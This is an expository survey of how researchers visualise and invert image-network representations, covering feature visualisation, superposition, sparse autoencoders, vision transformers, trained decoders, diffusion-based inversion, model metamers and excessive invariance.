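But a high inner product does not guarantee the right mixture. With v = (1, 1), an image that gives the two units activations of 10 and 0 scores 10, while one that gives them 4 and 4 scores only 8. The search would select the first image, although it excites just one of the units. Multiplying the score by the cosine of the angle between the code and v changes the scores to about 7.1 and 8, so the second image scores higher.

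### Units with several meanings

Channel 4e:55 of InceptionV1 is a well-known example of a misleading unit. *Feature Visualization* found that it responds to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether these images share some subtle property and concluded that they do not. The synthesised images contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. A unit that detects dog heads facing either way is not polysemantic, because the images it responds to all show the same kind of thing, even though they look different.

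Polysemantic units make it harder to trace how a network works. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why such units exist. One InceptionV1 layer has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no comparable unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it frees units for other uses. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

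Two units are enough to store three features in this way. Suppose the units can take negative values and the layer represents a cat by the activations (0.87, 0.5), a car by (−0.87, 0.5) and a bridge by (0, −1). These directions are 120 degrees apart. When the image shows only a cat, the inner products of its code with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that applies a ReLU to them gets 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the image shows a cat and a car, the code is (0, 1) and the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both objects register at half strength. The scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together.

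The second unit responds equally to cats and cars, and its activation is highest when the image is full of both, so a search on that unit would return an image that mixes them. A search along (0.87, 0.5) raises the cat signal and lowers the other two, so it should return an image of a cat.

This only helps if one knows which direction to use. According to *Feature Visualization*, earlier studies disagreed about whether random directions are as meaningful as single units. The paper reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. Single units are therefore a better guess than random directions, but in 2017 there was no good way to find the best directions.

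### Several pictures of one unit

One response is to keep the unit as the target and ask for several different images. *Feature Visualization* does this with a diversity term. For each image, it computes a table

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p),

where the sum runs over positions p and i and j are channels of a layer. An entry is large if two channels are strongly active in the same places. The search then raises the unit's activation on all the images while lowering the cosine similarity between their tables. Because the sum ignores where each p lies, moving an object to another part of the image barely changes the table, so the images have to differ in their patterns and not just in their layout.

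For one InceptionV1 channel, an ordinary search gave what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had curves running the other way, which suggested that the channel detects fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, and even included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the term can add features unrelated to the unit, because any difference between the images improves the score.

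*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) uses real images to find the different kinds of image that activate a unit. For a class unit, Nguyen and colleagues take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and compute their codes in AlexNet's second fully connected layer. They compress each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 and then to 2, group the points into ten clusters, and run one search per cluster, starting from an average of similar photographs. For "grocery store", the ten searches produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For two of the fruit images, AlexNet's top label was "custard apple" or "fig", and its second was "grocery store".

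For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 validation images that activated the unit most. The resulting pictures hardly differed in the first two convolutional layers. From the third layer upwards, they differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. However, the researcher has to choose the number of pictures without knowing how many meanings the unit has. The starting averages also contain colours and rough shapes from the photographs, so part of the variety comes from the dataset.

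### Circuits in InceptionV1

The circuits research of 2020 used these pictures mainly to form hypotheses, which other experiments then tested. Its best-studied case is a family of InceptionV1 units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves:

- Synthesised images contain curves.
- So do the dataset examples.
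- The units respond as expected to artificially drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When a photograph of a curve is rotated, one unit's activation fades as that of the next unit in the family rises.
- The weights feeding a curve unit combine simpler curve detectors along the path of the curve.
- Later units use the curve units to build circles and spirals.
- Weights set by hand according to this explanation produce similar behaviour.

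Setting the weights by hand is the most demanding test, because a wrong explanation would probably not produce a working detector. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compared the hand-built units with the originals on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. A synthesised image can't rule out that a unit has a second meaning, but looking at weaker activations can help. *Curve Detectors* classified dataset examples at many activation levels and concluded that any secondary function of these units must be rare.

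The same approach explained how the network recognises dog heads from both sides. Over several layers, separate units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either. A synthesised image of the later unit mixes both views into an impossible head, and only the weights show that the network first handles the two cases separately.

### Units that respond to a subject

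*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied feature visualisation to CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Some of CLIP's units respond to the same subject in different forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders, and to the written word "spider". In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic.

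A single image can't represent such a unit well, so Goh and colleagues steered the search towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They trained a linear classifier, with weights w, to distinguish images of the theme from other images by their activations g in an earlier layer. If f is the unit's activation as a function of g, the search maximises

f(g) + w · (g ⊙ ∇f(g)),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product g ⊙ ∇f(g) estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to the unit. Suppose that two earlier units both indicate faces and both have an activation of 5, but only one of them affects f. The simpler term w · g would reward both equally, and could add a face that has nothing to do with the unit. The product removes the irrelevant one.

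The pictures led to a testable prediction. One unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so writing dollar signs on a photograph should make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues pasted three dollar signs in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering about 7% of the pixels, and a classifier built on CLIP labelled 36.4% of them "piggy bank". When they used the word "trash" instead, the classifier labelled 95.4% "waste container".

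Maximising an activation still shows only what produces the strongest response. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that produced different activation levels in a unit that responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump, but the unit also responded more weakly to his colleagues, such as Mike Pence.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP often recognised San Francisco in photographs taken by staff members, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, even though the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspected that CLIP stores this information in a direction or some more complicated structure.

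### Directions learned by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a systematic way to find such directions. A common version takes the vector h of activations at one position and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. There are usually many more entries in z than in h, but only k of them are active at once. Each entry is a learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. In the example with two units, a sparse autoencoder with three features and k = 1 could learn the cat, car and bridge directions exactly, provided that the objects never appear together.

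To visualise a learned feature, one can maximise its entry in z. However, TopK sets a feature outside the k largest to 0, and a small change to the image leaves it at 0, so its gradient is zero and a search from noise may never start. Maximising the feature's value before TopK avoids this, and amounts to a search along a fixed direction, the feature's row of W_enc.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder without TopK on the last layer before the class scores in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Searching for an image that activates the feature most associated with golf balls produced round shapes and then the texture of a golf ball. This is an easy case, because a feature tied to one class at that layer is nearly a class score itself.

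A feature shared between classes was more informative. Its dataset examples were churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. When Flovik edited the classifier's weights to suppress the feature, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, a difference that the images alone would not have revealed.

### Vision transformers

The choice of target matters even more in vision transformers. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) synthesised images by maximising one entry of a vector, summed over all patch tokens, using total variation, jitter, random colour shifts and added noise. They first tried attention's query, key and value vectors. The inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token takes from the second, and the second token's value is the content it passes on. The images for entries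 of these vectors were mostly fine noise and looked much the same in early and deep layers.

Visualising the small fully connected network in each layer gave much clearer results. This network expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 768. Images for the 3,072 units progressed from textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones, and the method worked on 38 models.

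Ghiasi and colleagues think the 768-number vectors pack in too many concepts for single entries to be clear. Another explanation is that the entries of queries and keys have no special status. Rotating all the queries and keys in the same way leaves every inner product between them unchanged, so there is little reason for training to give any single entry a meaning. The non-linear function, by contrast, acts on each of the 3,072 units separately. Both explanations suggest looking for directions in the 768-number vectors rather than examining single entries.

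Ghiasi and colleagues also mapped where in a photograph each unit was active. For one unit, the synthesised image looked like gravel, and the strongest ImageNet example showed a lizard on a gravel road. The unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. This localisation disappears in the last layer, where tokens carry nearly the same information. Applying the classifier to single patch tokens gave 75.75% accuracy on average, compared with 84.20% when the classifier was used as normal.

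*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for directions by training sparse autoencoders on the token vectors at every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers labelled 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than single entries of the token vectors, in every layer. The labels progress from colours and lines to objects, and the features include curve detectors that together cover all angles, as in InceptionV1.

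Many early features seemed meaningless until the researchers displayed the most active patch along with the whole image. One feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner falls within a single patch. In a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, each patch is about 0.5% of the picture, so a viewer who sees only the whole image is unlikely to notice the corner.

Synthesising a whole image with jitter would also be a problem, because jitter moves the corner across patch boundaries and suppresses the alignment that the feature depends on. Optimising one patch without jitter makes more sense for such features. Other early features respond to a particular row or column of patches. They depend mainly on the position vectors that the network adds to the tokens, so changing the pixels may have little effect on them and a synthesised image may show nothing useful.

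Most recent studies describe learned features with real images, though Zhou and colleagues' guided diffusion on DINOv3 is an exception. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses dataset examples because synthetic images often fall outside the training distribution. But real images can still leave it unclear what a learned feature represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) reports two features that were active on nearly the same parts of the same photographs, although one represented whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was.

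To tell them apart, Gu and colleagues change the feature and look at the effect. If a feature has activation z and direction w in a patch's vector h, they replace h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and γ = 3 triples it. The edit changes only the patches where the feature is most active, and a trained decoder turns the result into an image. Adding the change to h, instead of using the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ, keeps the autoencoder's other errors out of the image.

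They tested this on 1,000 features, with five pairs of similar photographs for each. Given some evidence about a feature, the language model GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the photograph that activated it more, so guessing would give 50%. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence about the feature | Bird species (NABirds) | Car models | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
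| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and altered images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The altered images helped slightly with birds and cars, where features tend to be subtle, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Adding photographs that weakly activate the feature helped considerably more and requires no decoder. The altered images therefore seem most useful as a supplement when real examples fit two fine-grained interpretations.

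### Images made for the brain

Neuroscientists can use the same kind of search to find out what a part of the brain responds to. They fit a model that predicts recorded brain responses from a vision network's activations, then synthesise an image that maximises the predicted response. They can then record the brain's actual response to the image to check the prediction. This check is informative because an image that only exploits a quirk of the network, as a fooling image does, probably wouldn't excite the brain.

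In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used the activations of a single network layer to synthesise images that drove recorded responses in V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the approach to human fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels.

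Their model used recordings of six people watching two hours of film clips. It predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of about 78,000 activations from 21 layers of Inception V3. The target was therefore a direction, this time across many layers. Shinkle and Lescroart first rescaled the weights and subtracted the average over the voxels or regions under comparison. If two regions had weights of (4, 1) and (4, −1), for example, subtracting the average would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the search would target what distinguishes the regions rather than what excites both.

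The images for single voxels matched what was already known. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the visual field, and those for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths. Shinkle and Lescroart then made images for five whole regions and showed them to people in the scanner. In each of the two people whose results they report separately, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and one region for the other.

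They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. V3 (another early visual area), a body-selective region and a face-selective region each responded significantly more strongly to the images made for them. All these comparisons were with images made for other regions, so they support the predicted selectivity but do not show that synthetic images excite a region more than the best photographs would.

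Most of these regions already had well-known preferences, so the pictures were unlikely to reveal anything new. A stronger test would start with a region whose function was unknown. Shinkle and Lescroart found a candidate behind a known scene-selective area, where the synthesised images resembled upright bodies, but they have not yet tested this region with new recordings.

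## Inversion by trained decoders

A trained decoder is a second network that learns to turn codes back into images from many pairs of photographs and codes. Once trained, it converts any new code in a single pass, whereas inversion by gradient descent starts a new search for every photograph.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, whose weights stayed fixed. They trained the decoders on ImageNet photographs to reduce the squared difference between the output pixels and those of the original image. The decoder for the class scores passes the 1,000 scores through three fully connected layers and arranges the result as 256 channels of 4 by 4. Five "up-convolutional" layers then each double the grid's width and height, ending at 128 by 128 pixels. Each of these layers inserts zeros between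 the values and applies ordinary filters to the result.

A trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for their search. It also needs no derivatives of the network under study, so it can invert local binary patterns, a hand-designed representation on which gradient descent fails.

### Why the best answer is an average

Suppose that the photographs x₁, x₂ and so on all have the same code, and that they occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The decoder has to give one image f for all of them, and its expected error is

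Σₖ pₖ‖xₖ − f‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives Σₖ pₖ(xₖ − f) = 0. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the best f is Σₖ pₖxₖ, the average of all the photographs that share the code. If an edge lies in a slightly different place in each photograph, averaging blurs it. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much information the layer has lost.

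The average of the images that share a code may not have that code. Suppose a layer outputs only the difference between two pixels, |x₁ − x₂|, and the only photographs with the code 4 are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are equally common. If the decoder outputs (4, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 32 the other half, or 16 on average. If it outputs (2, 2), its error is always 8, so it learns to output this even grey, whose code is 0. A successful gradient search would return an image with the code 4, such as (4, 0) or the unnatural (7, 3), depending on where it started. That image would be sharp, but a viewer could not tell which of its properties the other pre-images share.

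The average also depends on which photographs are common, so a decoder learns a natural-image prior even though the loss doesn't include one. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG and SIFT codes from greyscale images and trained decoders to produce colour images from them. Sky, sea, grass and trees often came out in the right colours, though the codes contained no colour information. The decoders left other areas grey or coloured them wrongly. A correct colour in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the code contains that colour.

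### Colour and layout in the class probabilities

For AlexNet, the pixel error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But even the decoder for the class scores recovered the colours and rough position of large objects, in blurred form.

This result and those of the gradient searches can both be right, even though the searches returned flamingos scattered over the picture. A search can end at any image whose scores are close to the target, and the small remaining mismatch may be what distinguishes one layout from another. A decoder can learn to use such small differences, and it only has to distinguish between layouts that occur in photographs.

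Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether the colour came from the code by changing the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue. The decoder recovered the colour from the class scores each time. This is much better evidence than a correctly coloured lawn, because a decoder that relied on typical colours would be unlikely to produce a blue apple.

They then altered the scores before decoding them, either keeping the five largest and setting the other 995 to zero, or setting the five largest to zero and keeping the rest. The reconstruction depended little on the top five and much more on the rest, which correspond to categories with very small probabilities. For example, if the top score is 15 and two others are 3 and 1, the softmax gives those two probabilities of about 0.000006 and 0.0000008. The difference doesn't affect the label, but a decoder working from the scores receives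 them as 3 and 1. Together, the 995 lower scores describe how closely the image resembles each of the other categories.

The comparison is uneven, because one version removes 995 numbers and the other only five. Removing five scores at random would show whether the top five matter less than any others. The decoder was also never trained on scores altered in this way. Still, the test shows that the network's top predictions alone don't determine the picture.

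When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the AlexNet layers together with the decoder, reconstructions from late layers became far more accurate, although the codes were no larger. Much of the loss must therefore come from training AlexNet to classify rather than from the size of the codes. When they set all non-zero activations in the first fully connected layer to one fixed value, the reconstruction hardly changed, so almost everything the decoder used was in the pattern of which of the 4,096 units were active.

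### Losses that produce sharper pictures

Squared pixel error treats misplaced detail harshly. If a zebra pattern shifts by one stripe, its squared error is four times that of a plain grey image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, therefore trained decoders on a sum of three terms:

λ₁‖C(G(φ)) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(G(φ)) + λ₃‖G(φ) − x‖².

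Here φ is the code, x the photograph and G the decoder. The first term, the perceptual loss, compares the photograph and the decoded image by their codes in a network C, usually AlexNet up to its fifth convolutional layer. A small shift in an image changes these codes less than it changes the pixels. The second term, the adversarial loss, uses another network, D, which is trained at the same time to distinguish photographs from decoded images. D(G(φ)) is D's estimate of the probability that the decoded image is real. The third term is the earlier pixel error, which makes training more stable.

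The table gives errors as a percentage of the average distance between two test photographs, measured first in pixels and then between their codes in the layer being inverted.

| Method | Convolution 5 | Fully connected 1 | Fully connected 2 | Class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Decoder of 2015 | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
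| New decoder, pixel error only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| New decoder, all three terms | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The gradient search matches the class scores well, but its pixels are almost as far from the original as those of an unrelated photograph. The decoder trained on pixel error alone produces the images closest to the original in pixels, but their codes are 79% as far from the target as an unrelated photograph's, much as the grey answer (2, 2) had the wrong code. Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed reconstructions back into AlexNet and decoded them again, up to 20 times. Images from the three-term decoder changed little over several rounds, whereas those from the pixel-trained decoder quickly drifted away.

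The sharpness depends on the adversarial loss, and images produced without it were noisy. Removing only the perceptual loss kept the images sharp but introduced objects that were not in the photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurred average satisfies the remaining terms. The perceptual loss reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If a code indicates stripes but not their positions, the decoder must still put them somewhere to produce a realistic image, and a viewer who sees only one image cannot tell that the positions are invented.

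It would help to generate several different images from the same code, but adding random noise to the decoder's input did not seem promising. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that the training data contain only one photograph per code and that the loss does not reward variety. They left the problem open.

### Sampling several images from one code

Diffusion models offer a solution. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) trained one to remove noise from photographs, given each photograph's code as an extra input. At every step, the model's best prediction of the clean image is again an average, but only over photographs that fit both the code and the current noisy image.

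In the two-pixel example, suppose the noisy image is (3, 1). If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, there is a 62% chance that the original was (4, 0), so the best prediction is about (2.5, 1.5). If the standard deviation is 1, the original was almost certainly (4, 0), so the best prediction is very close to (4, 0). As the noise shrinks, the prediction changes from a blend of the possible images to a single sharp one. A different random start can lead to (0, 4) instead.

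Bordes and colleagues draw several samples per code. They treat what stays the same across the samples as information in the code, and what varies as information the network has discarded. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, a 2023 paper on predicting the codes of hidden image regions, uses the same decoder and rule.

The rule about shared properties is too strong. If a code conveys only "beach", every sample may have a blue sky because most beach photographs do. A safer test is to change one property of the photograph and see whether the samples change with it, as with the blue apple. Bordes and colleagues did this with networks trained by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. This method alters each photograph in several ways, such as cropping it or removing its colour, and trains the network to give the altered versions similar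 codes. Many researchers had assumed that the resulting codes were invariant to these changes.

When Bordes and colleagues changed the object's size, the background colours or whether the photograph was in colour, samples generated from the main network's codes changed too, which suggests that the codes retain this information. Only vertical shifts seemed to have no effect. During training, a small extra network called the projector sits on top of the main network, and the reward for similar codes applies to the projector's output. Samples from the projector's codes varied much more and no longer followed changes in background colour or the removal of colour. This fits the usual practice of discarding the projector after training, since classifiers built on the main network's codes were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those built on the projector's.

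Differences between samples decoded from the same code show that the code has lost information only if the decoder makes full use of the code. To check this, Bordes and colleagues ran their samples through the network again and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their codes were to each sample's. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR, both self-supervised networks, but 5.65 for a network trained with labels. Samples for the labelled network also varied more in background and style. Some of that variation may therefore come from a decoder that follows the code less closely, though a network trained with labels would also be expected to discard such detail.

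*FeatInv*, a more recent study, gives a clearer example of a decoder that makes little use of its code. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) conditioned a pretrained diffusion model on codes from three image classifiers and produced 10,000 reconstructions for each. One version received the last grid of activations with its spatial layout, and the other received only each channel's average over the grid. They compared the reconstructions with the originals by the cosine similarity of their codes at each position and by the classifier's top label.

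| Classifier | Full grid: similarity | Full grid: same label | Averages only: similarity | Averages only: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

The images made from averages still scored acceptably on a standard measure of realism. Their low similarity is partly unavoidable, since averages don't record where anything is. The labels are stronger evidence, because these classifiers compute them from the averages. An image that matched the averages would therefore keep its label. About four-fifths of the images changed label, so the decoder had produced plausible photographs that didn't match the averages it was given.

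The decoder has to fill in more detail as codes become more abstract. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a decoder with 415 million parameters that works from an encoder's final layer and turns a grey Christmas hat red. Its reconstructions reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.09 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 12% of the brightness range. The paper's own decoder has 89 million parameters, works from an early layer and reaches 30.25 decibels, or about 3%. To generate an image, the paper's method samples a deep code, then samples an early-layer code that fits it, and then decodes the early-layer code to pixels. This makes the final step more reliable, but if the deep code doesn't specify the hat's colour, the method still has to guess it when sampling the early-layer code.

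### Comparing current image encoders

Decoders trained on plain pixel error remain useful for comparisons because their training rewards invented detail less. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection to train the same type of decoder, with four transformer blocks followed by upsampling layers, for a range of vision transformers. They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its code and the original image's code in two networks, CLIP and SigLIP2.

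The main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two Google encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Its reconstructions were better at all four input sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels, according to both scoring networks. The second network was a useful check because SigLIP2 might give higher scores to images decoded from its own codes. The extra tasks probably explain the improvement, but the training data also differed somewhat, as only SigLIP2 used captions in many languages, and this may have contributed.

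In the wider ranking, encoders with large inputs did best, among them SAM (1,024 pixels), SigLIP2 (512) and InternViT (448). Allakhverdov and colleagues also conclude that training on image-based tasks, such as outlining objects or predicting hidden patches, preserves more of the image than training to match captions. Input size makes this part of the ranking hard to interpret, because SAM, for example, was trained to outline objects but also had the largest input. COCO photographs are mostly about 640 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 1,024 leaves less real detail in each patch to encode.

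A poor reconstruction can also result from a weak decoder or too little training data, so these scores set a lower limit on what an encoder retains.

In the same study, Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped red and blue in 1,024 photographs and computed the single rotation or reflection, Q, that best mapped SigLIP2's tokens for the original photographs to those for the swapped versions. When they applied Q to the tokens of new photographs, the decoder produced images with red and blue swapped. The decoder had not been trained on this task, so the result is good evidence that the final layer stores colour in a consistent form.

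Privacy researchers measure the same leakage. In *Position Matters*, for example, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) train decoders to find out how much of a private image a cloud server could reconstruct from the vision-transformer tokens that a device sends it.

### A calibrated backward pass

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) calibrates a backward pass that uses the network's own derivatives instead of a decoder, like the one in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*. The calibrated pass handles one channel at a time. Between stages, it rescales each channel of the backward signal to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale and offset, which are the only trained parameters. The final image is a sum over channels, weighted by how active each one was.

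Shu measured the results by structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the calibrated pass scored 0.417, an up-convolutional decoder 0.159 and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search 0.075. On CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-pixel images, the ranking depended on image size. With the images enlarged to 224 pixels, the decoder scored 0.603 and the calibrated pass 0.329. When Shu shrank the same outputs to 32 pixels, the decoder scored 0.275 and the calibrated pass 0.444.

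As a control, Shu ran the backward pass with untrained scales and offsets. Similarity fell from 0.378 to 0.014 on photographs of birds and from 0.473 to 0.068 on photographs of pets. For a vision transformer, the correlation between output and photograph was 0.217 with training, 0.009 without it and −0.038 for the plain derivatives. So rescaling the signal does not produce the picture without training, although 0.217 is still a weak match.

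This pass also needs the photograph, so the control does not show whether the picture comes from the code. The derivatives depend on which units were active in every earlier layer, and those layers retain far more of the photograph than the last one does. An up-convolutional decoder receives only the code, so the comparison is uneven. Dosovitskiy and Brox had made a similar point in 2015 about Zeiler and Fergus's method of projecting activations back to pixels, which reuses the positions of the maxima from intermediate pooling layers.

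The same doubt applies to Shu's main finding, that pictures traced back from single deep channels still show the whole scene. Shu concludes that the channels share scene content, but the scene could instead come from the derivatives, which the channels also share. One test would be to send one photograph's activations back through the derivatives of another. If the second photograph appeared, the picture would have come mainly from the derivatives.

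## Images that a network cannot tell apart

Most of the methods described so far produce one picture per code. To see what a layer ignores, we need to look at what varies across all the images that produce the same code (its pre-images). Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore compared several reconstructions of each photograph. Later researchers tested whether people and other networks could identify the pre-images.

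### Model metamers

In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather, Durango and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). A model metamer is an image or sound that produces the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network, which makes it a pre-image of those activations. Feather and colleagues generated metamers by gradient descent from noise and found that the networks' invariances differed from those of human perception, especially in late layers.

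Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used no regulariser, because a natural-image prior would hide the differences they were looking for. The network had to give each metamer the same label as the original, and the metamer's code had to match the original's far better than the codes of random pairs of training examples match each other.

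People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The metamers came from ten networks, tested in two experiments with 22 and 21 participants. Metamers from early stages resembled the photographs. People recognised fewer of those from deeper stages, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages, although the networks still classified these images as accurately as they did the photographs. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no consistent pattern.

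Feather and colleagues asked people to categorise the images because asking whether two images look the same would be too strict a test. People can easily tell apart two photographs of the same dog, but a classifier can give both the same code without error. If people cannot name the object in a metamer, the network has an invariance that human recognition lacks.

Category labels did not explain the decline in recognisability, because self-supervised networks gave similar results. A reliance on texture did not explain it either, because training on images with altered textures did not help. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same decline for sounds. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty made AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, but still much less so than photographs.

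The test can rule out a network as a model of human recognition, but passing it is weak evidence that the network is a good one. A network that only copied its input would pass, because each photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself.

### One network's metamers shown to another

Feather and colleagues tested whether classifying photographs requires these invariances by showing each network's metamers to all the others. If it does, the other networks should recognise them. They generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely those that people also recognised. Many of a network's invariances therefore seem to be specific to that network.

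An image that exploits one network's peculiarities is unlikely to match the codes of other networks, which suggests searching for images that match the codes of several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) does this by switching to a different network every few steps of the search. Its late-layer metamers can look natural and recognisable, while those made for single networks remain unrecognisable.

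People might have peculiar invariances of their own, but researchers cannot run gradient descent on a brain to check. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture considerably reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so a recognition system need not have so many. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) looks for human metamers through behaviour. People view a scene and then a generated version of it, which counts as a metamer if they answer "same". Their answer depends on what they remember of the first image, so the test measures memory as well as perception.

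### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents pre-images that look like photographs of something other than the original image. This addresses the objection to noise-like metamers that nobody will ever show a network such images.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" describes a classifier F that can be inverted exactly, so its final code has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000, called z_s, are the class scores. The rest, called z_n, have no effect on the decision. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, z_n would contain 149,528 numbers. The classifier is still about as accurate as ResNet18, with an error on ImageNet of 29.5% compared with 30.4%.

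Jacobsen and colleagues then took the scores from photograph A and the unused numbers from photograph B, and ran the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B)).

An image synthesised using an invertible network received the same 1,000 class scores as one image but looked like another. The method could combine practically any image content with any set of scores. A gradient search on ResNet152, an ordinary network, had the same result, so the invertible design is not the cause.

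Excessive invariance occurs when the meaning of an image changes but the network's output stays the same. It is the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the network's label.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards the network only for getting the label right. If I(a; b) is the information that a and b give about each other, the information that an image x gives about its label y splits into two parts:

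I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The second part is the information about the label that z_n adds once z_s is known. Suppose the images show ten equally common digits, and the position of one extra pixel marks which digit is shown. The label contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, all of which the pixel supplies. Once z_s encodes the pixel's position, the second part is zero, and the network gains nothing in training by also encoding the digit's shape. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a ResNet on such images. It made no errors on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel.

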